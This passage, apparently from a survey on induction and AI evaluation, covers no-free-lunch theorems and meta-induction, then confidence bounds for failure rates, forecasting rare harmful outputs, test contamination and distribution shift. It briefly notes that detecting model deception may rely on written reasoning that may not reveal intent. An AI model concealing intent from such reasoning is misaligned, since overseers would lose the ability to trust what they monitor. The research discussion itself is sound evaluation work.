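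Real populations don't start like this. Molecules can form simple computing devices, so functions with small circuits are probably more common at the start, and selection can then favour those that generalise. This may help explain why evolved brains learn well. But biologists discovered these facts by induction, so the facts can't justify induction without already assuming it.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to careers. Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another that Jones will win from now on. If all possible worlds count equally, the two observers do equally well on problems that neither has seen. Most people would still bet on Smith, but their confidence rests on the belief that track records tend to continue.

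Ebtekar and colleagues use this argument against Goldblum and colleagues. They don't dispute the shared structure, but they ask in which language it is simple and why we should expect it in the next problem. Goldblum and colleagues' account can explain past success without answers to these questions. It needs them only if someone offers it as a reason to trust a learner on an entirely new kind of problem.

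### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the demand for an ultimate justification is a mistake. They think discussions of the no-free-lunch theorems, like Hume's argument, rest on the questionable assumption that our methods need support from a general principle that the world is suited to induction. They draw on philosophers who reject any such principle and hold that inductive inferences are supported locally, by what people know about a particular subject.

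They apply this to machine learning by distinguishing two kinds of learner. A data-only learner receives only data, so its bias is built in. A *model-dependent* learner also receives a model, or hypothesis class, which the user chooses for each application. Cross-validation is model-dependent because the user supplies the list of candidates, and so is empirical risk minimisation, because it needs a class of rules to choose from. We can reasonably demand that such a learner do as well as possible relative to the model it receives, but not that it make up for a bad model.

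By this standard, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation. Suppose a company has two filters, one with a true error rate of 10% and one with 40%, and tests both on 1,000 independent emails. The chance that the worse filter makes no more errors than the better one is below $10^{-19}$, so cross-validation almost certainly picks the better filter and anti-cross-validation the worse one. This holds for every distribution on which the filters have these error rates. It is consistent with Wolpert's average because, for nearly all the targets in that average, both filters err about half the time, so it hardly matters which one is picked.

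Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede the core of the theorems, that every data-only procedure must have an inductive bias. They also concede that a learner combined with a model supplied by the user is such a procedure. Their justification covers the learner, and the user has to defend the model. The company might defend a filter that scores words by saying that spammers need certain words to sell their products. If a sceptic asks how it learned this, the company will have to rely on earlier mail. Such local knowledge doesn't answer Hume, but unlike a general appeal to simplicity, it gives colleagues a specific claim to check.

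### Meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz wants to answer Hume. His *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) distinguishes showing that a method is *reliable*, meaning that it will do better than chance, from showing that it is *optimal*, meaning that no available method will do better. He accepts that nobody can prove reliability in advance, since there are possible worlds in which every method fails. Reichenbach tried to prove that ordinary induction is optimal, but a clairvoyant might beat it. Schurz responds by applying induction to the methods themselves. A *meta-inductivist* follows the track records of all the methods available to her, including any clairvoyants, and bases her own predictions on those methods' predictions.

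Copying the method with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose Ann is wrong on the first day and right on the second, and keeps alternating, while Bob does the reverse. Someone who copies the leader, and copies Ann when they are tied, is wrong every day. She follows Ann on the first day, when Bob takes the lead, and Bob on the second, when Ann draws level. Ann and Bob are each right half the time, so the copier's regret grows by one every two days. Wolpert introduces the subject with this copying rule and says it won't often lead to large regret, but Schurz notes in his reply that the rule isn't universally optimal.

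He therefore uses a weighted average of the methods' predictions. With $m$ methods and $n$ rounds played, method $i$ has the weight $e^{\eta S_i}$, where $S_i$ measures its success so far and $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln(m)/(n+1)}$. With two methods and 99 rounds, $\eta$ is 0.24, and a method that is 20 points ahead has about 111 times the weight of the other. For every possible sequence of events, the success rate of this average satisfies

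$$\text{best success rate} - \text{own success rate} \leq 1.77\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}.$$

With ten methods, the meta-inductivist is at most 8.5 percentage points behind the best one after 1,000 rounds and at most 0.85 points behind after 100,000. These bounds assume no prior and hold even if some of the methods are designed to deceive her.

Schurz first argues that the theorem justifies meta-induction in advance, without assuming anything about the future. He then argues that the meta-inductivist is justified in continuing to favour ordinary inductive methods, because they have so far been more successful than their rivals. He says this second step isn't circular, because the first didn't rely on induction.

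Schurz acknowledges that meta-induction can't succeed unless the pool contains a competent method, and that it competes only with methods whose predictions and records are available. The theorem requires a loss function for which averaging predictions makes sense. For yes-or-no forecasts, Schurz proposes a group of $k$ forecasters who divide their answers in proportion to the weights, which adds up to $1/(2k)$ to the regret. This bound applies to the group's average success, so it gives no assurance to a single company deciding whether to release a system. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns the outcome of each round before the next, but someone who tests an AI system and then hears nothing about its use gets no such feedback.

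### Wolpert's answer

Wolpert accepts that combining methods works in practice. He reports that stacking, a technique for combining learners, outperformed 203 alternatives at predicting missing links in networks. He objects to the justification. When every target counts equally, the meta-inductivist has the same expected loss as everyone else, although her regret is guaranteed to be small. A small example shows how both can be true. Two forecasters predict whether breakfast will be tasty on two mornings. One always says "bad" and the other "tasty". A meta-inductivist says "50%" on the first morning, for a loss of 0.5, and on the second morning copies whoever was right on the first. The table gives total losses.

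| Breakfasts | Always "bad" | Always "tasty" | Meta-inductivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uniform average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest regret | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Compared with the forecaster who always says "bad", the meta-inductivist loses by 0.5 in three histories and wins by 1.5 in the fourth. Wolpert calls such lopsided comparisons "head-to-head" distinctions and accepts that they are free lunches, but he denies that they solve Hume's problem. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, a person should choose the method with the lowest expected loss under her own prior, regardless of how the losses of two methods vary together. He also thinks the guarantees mean little for actual science, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and don't switch between them after every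 experiment.

He adds that no method is guaranteed to succeed wherever some method does. Suppose every breakfast in the training data was bad and all later ones are tasty. Cross-validation picks the rule "predict the more common label" and is wrong from then on, while anti-cross-validation picks the reverse rule and is always right. Schurz grants this, but replies that his theorem covers only accessible methods. If the meta-inductivist can see the predictions of anti-cross-validation, she will follow them once they have proved better for long enough.

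Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about priors. In the table, the uniform average gives each pattern of breakfasts a weight of 1/4. Another prior, which goes back to Laplace, gives equal weight to each number of tasty breakfasts, so none gets 1/3, two gets 1/3, and each of the two ways of having one gets 1/6. Under this prior, the meta-inductivist's expected loss is 0.83, while that of the other two forecasters is still 1. Wolpert thinks Schurz favours this prior and objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it, because they support equal weights for patterns. Schurz answers that he favours neither prior, and that measured frequencies in physics don't refute a prior in his sense, which is a degree of belief held before any experience.

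They disagree less about the theorem itself than the tone of the exchange suggests. Schurz concedes that with yes-or-no events and a loss proportional to the distance between prediction and outcome, the uniform average of short-run regret is the same for every method (0.5 for all three in the table). He thinks a small, certain regret is worth accepting for protection against a large one. For the long run, he says that the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods, even though there are uncountably many of them, and that we shouldn't rule them out from the start.

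The remaining question is whether low regret alone is a reason to choose a method. Someone who trusts her prior doesn't need a guarantee of low regret, because she can work out which method she expects to do best. The guarantee is more attractive to someone who has no prior she would defend and can see how each method performs as she goes along, but it doesn't tell her how well the best of those methods will do.

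## What a test shows when deployment matches it

An evaluator can estimate how often a finished system fails on a fixed distribution of cases by drawing cases at random from that distribution, running the system on each, and counting the failures. She needs no prior and no pool of rival methods. If the system fails on 3% of the distribution, each case she draws has a 3% chance of producing a failure. This is true whether the system is a neural network, a table of stored answers, or a person typing replies.

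This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a system fails on 30,000 of a million equally likely questions. After testing it on 1,000 random questions, the evaluator can't tell which of the others it fails on. But it will probably fail on about 3% of her sample, however the failures are scattered among the million. Random sampling connects the tested questions to the untested ones, as an inductive bias does for a learner, but it supports a conclusion only about the overall failure rate.

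Her cases do need to be i.i.d. draws from the distribution the system will meet in deployment. They must also be fresh, meaning that nothing about the system depends on which cases she drew, and she must be able to recognise a failure.

### The margin of error

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the system fails on case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $p$ be the true failure rate, and let $\hat{p}$ be the observed rate in $n$ cases. A non-negative quantity exceeds $t$ times its mean with probability at most $1/t$. Applying this to $e^{\lambda n(\hat{p}-p)}$, for any $\lambda > 0$, gives

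$$\Pr[\hat{p} - p \geq \varepsilon] \leq e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda (X_i - p)}\right].$$

The product has one factor per case because the cases are independent. The logarithm of each factor, as a function of $\lambda$, starts at zero with zero slope. Its second derivative is the variance of a variable that is always 0 or 1, which is never more than 1/4, so each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The whole bound is then $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$. It is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, the inequality behind the Occam bound. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the total. Setting $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to the accepted chance of error $\delta$ gives the Hoeffding interval, $\hat{p} \pm \varepsilon$ with

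$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{3.689/2000} = 0.043$, or 4.3 percentage points either way. If the system fails on 30 of the 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 0 to 7.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 cases give the same margin for a chatbot as for a spam filter.

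The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new cases, at most 5% of her intervals would miss the true failure rate. She would need a prior over failure rates to say that this system's true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside the interval she computed.

### No failures observed

The Hoeffding interval allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%, so it is needlessly wide for systems that rarely fail. When a test produces no failures at all, a direct calculation is much tighter. A system with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. The rates that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time are those with

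$$(1-p)^n \geq 0.05, \qquad \text{or approximately} \qquad p \leq \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

To get the bound down to 1 in 100,000, she needs about 300,000 clean cases. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that bound still allows 1,000 failures a day. To lower that to one a day, she would need 300 million clean cases, which equals three days of actual use. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that.

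Such a result can also change the opinion of someone who does have a prior. Suppose she thinks the rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 138 clean prompts double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply those odds by ten. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has enough prompts for either change, if the requests are close to independent. Kaur thinks critics of safety benchmarks tend to overlook how much a clean result establishes at rates like these.

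### Getting realistic cases and scoring them

A company with an earlier product can test a new model on cases from the recent past, since it can't draw them from the future. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with a released model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for misbehaviour. The researchers left out business customers, programming sessions and conversations with attached files, so the misbehaviour rates they report describe only the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

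They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the threshold was 0.00286%, or 20 expected appearances. A behaviour that common has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The rule of three would give a threshold almost seven times lower, but it applies only if someone notices the first failure. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

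Scoring errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of cases, and the grader catches 80% of the failures but also flags 1% of the good replies. The measured failure rate is $0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.01 = 1.08\%$, more than ten times the true rate, and over 90% of the flagged replies are false alarms. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Some failures are also hard to define from the reply alone. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intent.

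Another practical problem is that developers look at the results as they come in and stop when they like them. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 299 cases in a row. If the developer throws away each failed run and starts again with the same system, it will eventually pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next session will produce a failure of a type not seen before. It focuses on new types because developers can often fix the ones they know about, and the bound holds no matter when the developer stops testing. In the method, an imaginary gambler bets before each session that no new type will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were 1%. If the chance is really 1% or more,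 he can't expect to profit, and his money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. If it does grow twentyfold, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%. Since that chance falls as testing goes on, Li and colleagues have the gambler start a new series of bets at every session and divide his stake among the series.

On recorded sessions of AI programming assistants, their bound was tighter than a standard one that holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. But they point out that no number of sessions can be guaranteed beforehand to be enough. For any number, some distribution has so many rare types of failure that almost every session would still reveal a new type.

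### Forecasting rarer failures

Since clean tests give such weak bounds, some researchers try to get more information from each test case. A language model's replies are partly random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the probability of such an answer the request's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every request in a test, then use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger deployment.

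To do this, they need an assumption about the tail, the rare requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities. They assume that if each probability is written as $10^{-k}$, then $k$ for the most dangerous requests shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The first two rows of the table use invented values, and the other rows extend them.

| Number of requests | $k$ for the most dangerous request | Elicitation probability |
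|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, where a request with elicitation probability $p$ has the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The line relates the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some support for using a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that fits such a line. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training.

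They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions and tested the method on several Claude models. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

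These forecasts are useful because no ordinary pass-or-fail test would detect what they predict, but they depend on the tail continuing smoothly. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case its ten highest scores would show no trace of the problem. A smooth tail and a tail with such a jump would then fit the test results equally well, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds. Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from thousands of requests to billions is a much longer extrapolation. They also always drew test and deployment requests from the same distribution.

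Other methods estimate how often rare failures happen without assuming a shape for the tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that alters a model's internal activations to make it less safe, samples replies from the altered model, and corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the original would give it once in 10 million, each occurrence in the sample counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. The method needs access to the model's internals and gives an estimate for one request at a time.

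*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours, such as extremely long answers, using only the model's replies. The method works in stages. For example, it might keep the 10% of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations on those, and again keep the top 10%. After five stages, the remaining prompts represent about one in 100,000 of the original distribution. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. The method avoids the assumption about the tail, but a program builds its prompts from random numbers, so they follow a distribution that no user's requests follow. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour will be in deployment.

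A search of this kind can also fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one common method often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Without further checks, an evaluator can't tell whether the model almost never produces those outputs or the search missed the inputs that trigger them.

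### When the system may have seen the test

All the calculations so far assume fresh cases. That is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet, because its training data may include the test questions or the web pages they were based on. This is called *contamination*. Even a secret test can leak, for instance if a developer collects the questions that evaluators send to its system and trains on them.

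Talwar (2026) asks in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* what an evaluator can still learn if the developer may have had access to the whole test. Suppose system A answers every question correctly, while system B has memorised the test and answers every other question wrongly. Their outputs on the test are identical, so the evaluator must give both the same estimated failure rate. If 60% of users' questions are not in the test, the true failure rates are 0 and 60%, and the estimate is off by at least 30 percentage points for one of the systems. The Hoeffding interval doesn't help, because its proof requires each test case to have the same chance of failure as a case in deployment, and for system B those chances are 0 and 60%.

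An evaluator who sees only a chatbot's outputs on the test cases can predict how it will perform in deployment only if the test contains most of what users will ask. Talwar proves that accurate evaluation from outputs alone is possible exactly when the distribution of inputs is concentrated, that is, when a fairly small set of inputs accounts for nearly all of it. His example is a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many riders will ask "How much is a monthly pass?", and it doesn't matter whether the chatbot works out the answer or remembers it from training. Removing the question from the test because it appears online would make the test less accurate. If 200 questions cover 95% of what riders ask and the chatbot gets all of them right, its failure rate is at most about 5%, even if it fails on everything else.

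Talwar's procedure works this way, counting every question without a recorded answer as a failure. The evaluator can also estimate from the sample how concentrated the distribution is. If it isn't concentrated, her upper bound on the failure rate is still valid but may be too high to be useful. The procedure also needs a larger test than one that uses fresh cases. The number of fresh cases she needs doesn't depend on how many different questions people ask, but here the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the number of common questions. With a smaller sample, a system could fail on exactly the questions that happen to be rarer in the sample than in real use.

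Some real distributions are concentrated. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 different words account for almost 93% of the total, so a moderate list of words could be enough to test a program that reads English aloud. Talwar also cites a finding that over 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 kinds of task. This is weaker support than it looks, because the theorem is about repeated inputs, and two people who want help with a cover letter rarely send the same message. An evaluator who treats their messages as one case assumes the system handles both equally well.

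If the evaluator can ask the system more questions, she can sometimes detect memorisation. New questions with known answers would restore the fresh test, so Talwar considers new questions whose answers she doesn't know. These help if the target has a known structure. For example, suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label is 1 when an odd number of 1s fall in certain hidden positions. If two strings are combined into a third that has a 1 only where they differ, the third string's label is 1 exactly when the labels of the first two differ. To check a test string $x$, the evaluator picks a random string $r$, asks the system about $r$ and about the combination of $x$ and $r$, and uses the two answers to work out what the label of $x$ should be. If the strings are long, a system that has memorised $x$ is very unlikely to have memorised either of the others.

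If the labels she works out match the known ones on enough test cases, she can use the same method on fresh strings and count how often the system's direct answers disagree with the labels she gets. She still needs enough labelled cases to identify the hidden positions, and Talwar proves that no number of unlabelled questions can make up for a shortage. She must also know that the target follows a rule of this kind, and nobody has such a rule for good legal advice. A roughly similar check in practice is to shuffle the options in a multiple-choice test, which shouldn't change the right answer. Talwar cites experiments in which shuffling significantly lowered models' scores.

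A contaminated test may still be good enough for comparing systems. When researchers collected new photographs the same way a popular image benchmark had, the programs scored noticeably lower on them but ranked in mostly the same order. Talwar's impossibility result also allows for systems as perverse as B. He leaves open whether a milder assumption about how developers train their systems would be enough, and whether an evaluator could check it.

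## What a test shows when deployment differs from it

A random sample of cases supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. When deployment draws on another distribution, the evaluator can often collect the inputs that users send, but she rarely has the correct answers because producing them takes expert time. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that these unlabelled inputs are not enough to work out a classifier's accuracy without assumptions about how deployment differs from the test. This holds even for someone who knows the whole test distribution and exactly how often each input occurs in deployment.

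### Two shifts with the same inputs

Suppose the email company's filter marks as spam every email that contains a link. In a test set of 1,000 emails, all 100 spam emails contain a link, and so do 100 of the 900 wanted ones. The filter's error rate is therefore 10%. A year later, 600 of every 1,000 emails contain a link, and nobody has labelled the new mail.

The sales team, whose mail is full of links both good and bad, may now receive a larger share of the mail. In that case, an email with a link is as likely to be spam as before, which is covariate shift. Alternatively, spammers may have become more active, while spam and wanted mail each look the same as before, which is label shift. Under label shift, all spam still has a link, and so does one in nine wanted emails. The 400 emails without links are therefore eight ninths of the wanted mail, so 450 emails are wanted and 50 of those have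 links.

| | Test | Deployment, covariate shift | Deployment, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam with a link | 100 | 300 | 550 |
| Wanted, with a link | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| Wanted, no link | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Filter's error rate | 10% | 30% | 5% |

The error rate has either tripled or halved, and the unlabelled mail is the same in both cases. Any method that uses only the test set and the unlabelled mail gives the same estimate in both, so that estimate is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in at least one of them.

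The general theorem is that an evaluator can work out an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible relation $q(y\mid x)$ between inputs and labels. If only one relation is possible, the evaluator can compute the error rate by averaging the probability of error over the deployment inputs. If two are possible, consider a classifier that picks a label less likely under the first relation than under the second wherever the two differ. Its error rate is higher under the first, but the evaluator can't tell which rate is correct because the available information fits both relations. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier.

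The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, and a particular one may escape. Suppose half of the test mail is spam, and 90% of spam and 10% of wanted mail contain links. The filter then errs on 10% of mail under covariate shift and under label shift alike. (Garg and colleagues claim, for a similar example with two bell curves, that the two error rates differ for every classifier. That is too strong, because one term in their calculation has the wrong sign.)

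Collecting more unlabelled mail doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution but can't show which of the compatible labellings is true.

Researchers still build methods that estimate a classifier's error rate without labels from deployment, and some work well on the shifts they have been tested on. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the classifier's own confidence. If the test error rate is 10%, they find the confidence level that 10% of test cases fall below. If 25% of the deployment inputs fall below the same level, they predict an error rate of 25%. On natural shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On four datasets where the classes stayed the same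 but deployment included new kinds of members, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog, the estimates were off by between 7 and 18 points on average, which was still better than rival methods.

*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes covariate shift with unchanged label proportions. Its estimates were off by 1.8 to 2.9 points on average, but the tests covered only artificial corruptions such as blur and fog. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence scores separately for each class and reports accurate estimates under "a range of domain shifts", though by the theorem no such range can include every shift.

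### What a limit on the shift buys

An evaluator of an unchanged AI system is in a slightly better position than the email company, because she knows that she faces a covariate shift. The failure rate $r(x)$ on each complete input $x$ stays the same, and only the frequencies change, from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$. Suppose she can also assume that no input is more than $B$ times as common in deployment as in the test. Then

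$$R_q = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) \;\leq\; B\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) = B\,R_p.$$

If the system fails on 0.1% of test cases and $B = 50$, it fails on at most 5% of cases in deployment. The failure rate reaches 5% if all the failures come from one kind of request that becomes 50 times as common.

A larger $B$ requires a larger test. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean cases give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% on the test distribution. To get the same assurance about a deployment with $B = 50$, she needs a bound of 0.002% on the test distribution, which takes 150,000 clean cases.

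Another way to limit the shift is by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|, \qquad R_q \leq R_p + \mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

A total variation of 0.1 means 10% of the probability has moved. At worst, it has moved from inputs the system always handles to inputs on which it always fails, so a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to 10.1%.

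Neither bound is always the better one. The table starts from a test failure rate of 0.1% each time.

| Change from test to deployment | $B$ | TV | Limit from $B$ | Limit from TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of request goes from 2% of cases to all of them | 50 | 0.98 | 5% | 98.1% |
| One kind goes from one in a million to one in a thousand | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.2% |
| A kind absent from the test makes up 10% of cases | none | 0.1 | none | 10.1% |

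In the last row, total variation still limits the overall failure rate, but only because the new requests are a small share of the total. There is no bound on the failure rate for the new requests themselves, so the system might fail on every one of them. An evaluator who reports "at most 10.1%" could therefore be describing a product that never works for one customer in ten.

Both bounds are also easy to misapply. They hold for exact inputs, but evaluators usually record broad types such as "legal question". If legal questions are as common in deployment as in the test but much longer, the ratio for the recorded type is 1, while the ratio for the actual inputs may be enormous. The bound on recorded types is valid only if the failure rate within each type stays the same. Before release, evaluators also have to forecast $B$, which depends on what people will do. If one user finds a request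 that makes the system fail and posts it online, that request can become far more than fifty times as frequent.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a looser form of the total-variation bound, with an extra term for inputs whose correct label has changed. They point out that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, so an evaluator can't count on measuring it accurately even after release.

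### Importance weighting

If the evaluator knows how the frequencies have changed, she can do better than a bound. *Importance weighting* means counting each test case in proportion to how much more common it is in deployment:

$$R_q = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right].$$

In the spam example, emails with links go from 20% to 60% of the mail, so each gets a weight of 3, and the rest get a weight of 1/2. The filter's 100 mistakes all have links, so they count as 300, which gives the 30% error rate in the table. Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead. Wanted mail falls from 90% to 45%, so each mistake gets a weight of 1/2, and the estimate is 5%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and choosing which weights to use requires information from outside the data.

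The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment must have some chance of occurring in the test. Suppose the filter errs on 3% of English mail, the test set is entirely English, and half of the new mail is in Portuguese. Each English email gets a weight of 1/2, so the weighted error rate is 1.5%. Because the test set has no Portuguese mail, this figure includes no errors from the Portuguese half. The true rate could be anything from 1.5% to 51.5%. If the company rescales the weights to add up to one, it gets 3%, which assumes that the filter handles Portuguese as well as English.

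Weighted estimates can also be unreliable when a kind of request is common in deployment but rare in the test. If it makes up one in 1,000 test cases and half of deployment, each such case gets a weight of 500. A test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including none. If it includes exactly one, whether the system passes that case changes the estimate by 50 percentage points. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the whole test is then about as informative as four cases drawn from deployment.

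Newer methods try to control these weights. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) looks for the distribution closest to the test distribution that matches selected statistics of the deployment inputs, and reports estimates of deployment error 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. The method also needs assumptions about what stays the same, and the paper describes the problem in its introduction as ill-posed without them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free methods commonly assume an unchanged $p(y\mid x)$, and studies the case in which the population changes and the data become faulty at the same time.

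The available labels may come from a skewed selection of cases. For instance, a hospital has test results only for patients a doctor chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both this and covariate shift, assuming that the selection depended only on recorded features. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true risk than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. An AI company that reviews only the conversations its users complain about has the same selection problem.

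### Bounds from a class of rules

Total variation covers every set of inputs, including sets on which no realistic classifier would go wrong. Ben-David and colleagues get a smaller and more measurable quantity by considering only the rules in a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. For every rule $h$ in the class,

$$R_q(h) \leq R_p(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p,q) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error rate on the test distribution. The second is a *divergence*, the largest change between test and deployment in the rate at which any two rules in the class disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the test and deployment errors of the best joint rule $h^*$, the rule in the class for which that sum is lowest.

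The proof takes three steps. In deployment, $h$ is wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment exceeds the rate in the test by at most the second term. In the test, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Together, these steps show that the deployment error of $h$ is at most the sum of its test error, the second term, and the errors of $h^*$ in the test and in deployment.

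For the four filters that look only at whether an email has a link, the second term is 40%, because the share of mail with links rises from 20% to 60%. Under label shift, the best joint rule is the company's own filter, with errors of 10% and 5%, so the bound is $10 + 40 + 15 = 65\%$. Under covariate shift, the lowest possible sum of the two errors is $10 + 30 = 40\%$, so the bound is $10 + 40 + 40 = 90\%$. The true error rates are 5% and 30%, so both bounds hold, but they are too high to be reassuring.

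Unlike total variation, the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled inputs if the class has finite VC dimension. One trains a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. But $\lambda$ depends on the deployment labels, so it was 15% in one scenario and 40% in the other even though the mail was identical. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small, meaning that some single rule does well in both places. If the class is very rich, its rules can disagree on almost any set of inputs, so the divergence approaches total variation and loses its advantage over it.

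*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even a better algorithm can't do without these assumptions. Covariate shift with either similar input distributions or a good joint rule, but not both, is not enough for successful learning.

In an email version of their first example, every email has a number, and each filter in the class flags all emails below some threshold. The training mail has odd numbers from 1 to 999 and is all wanted. The deployment mail has even numbers from 2 to 1,000 and is all spam. Covariate shift holds because one fixed rule, "even means spam", labels both sets correctly. The input distributions look alike because any run of consecutive numbers contains nearly the same share of each. The class contains a filter that is perfect on the training mail and another that is perfect on the deployment mail. A learner that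 fits its training data flags nothing and is wrong about every email in deployment. It cannot detect this, because everything it has seen is also consistent with the even-numbered mail being wanted.

The example has no overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability in training would technically restore it without changing anything in practice. Covariate shift is a weak assumption when possible inputs far outnumber examples, because the same input rarely appears in both samples and almost any labels are consistent with the assumption. Ben-David and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks with identical training data where reweighting the data greatly helps the learner on one task and badly harms it on the other.

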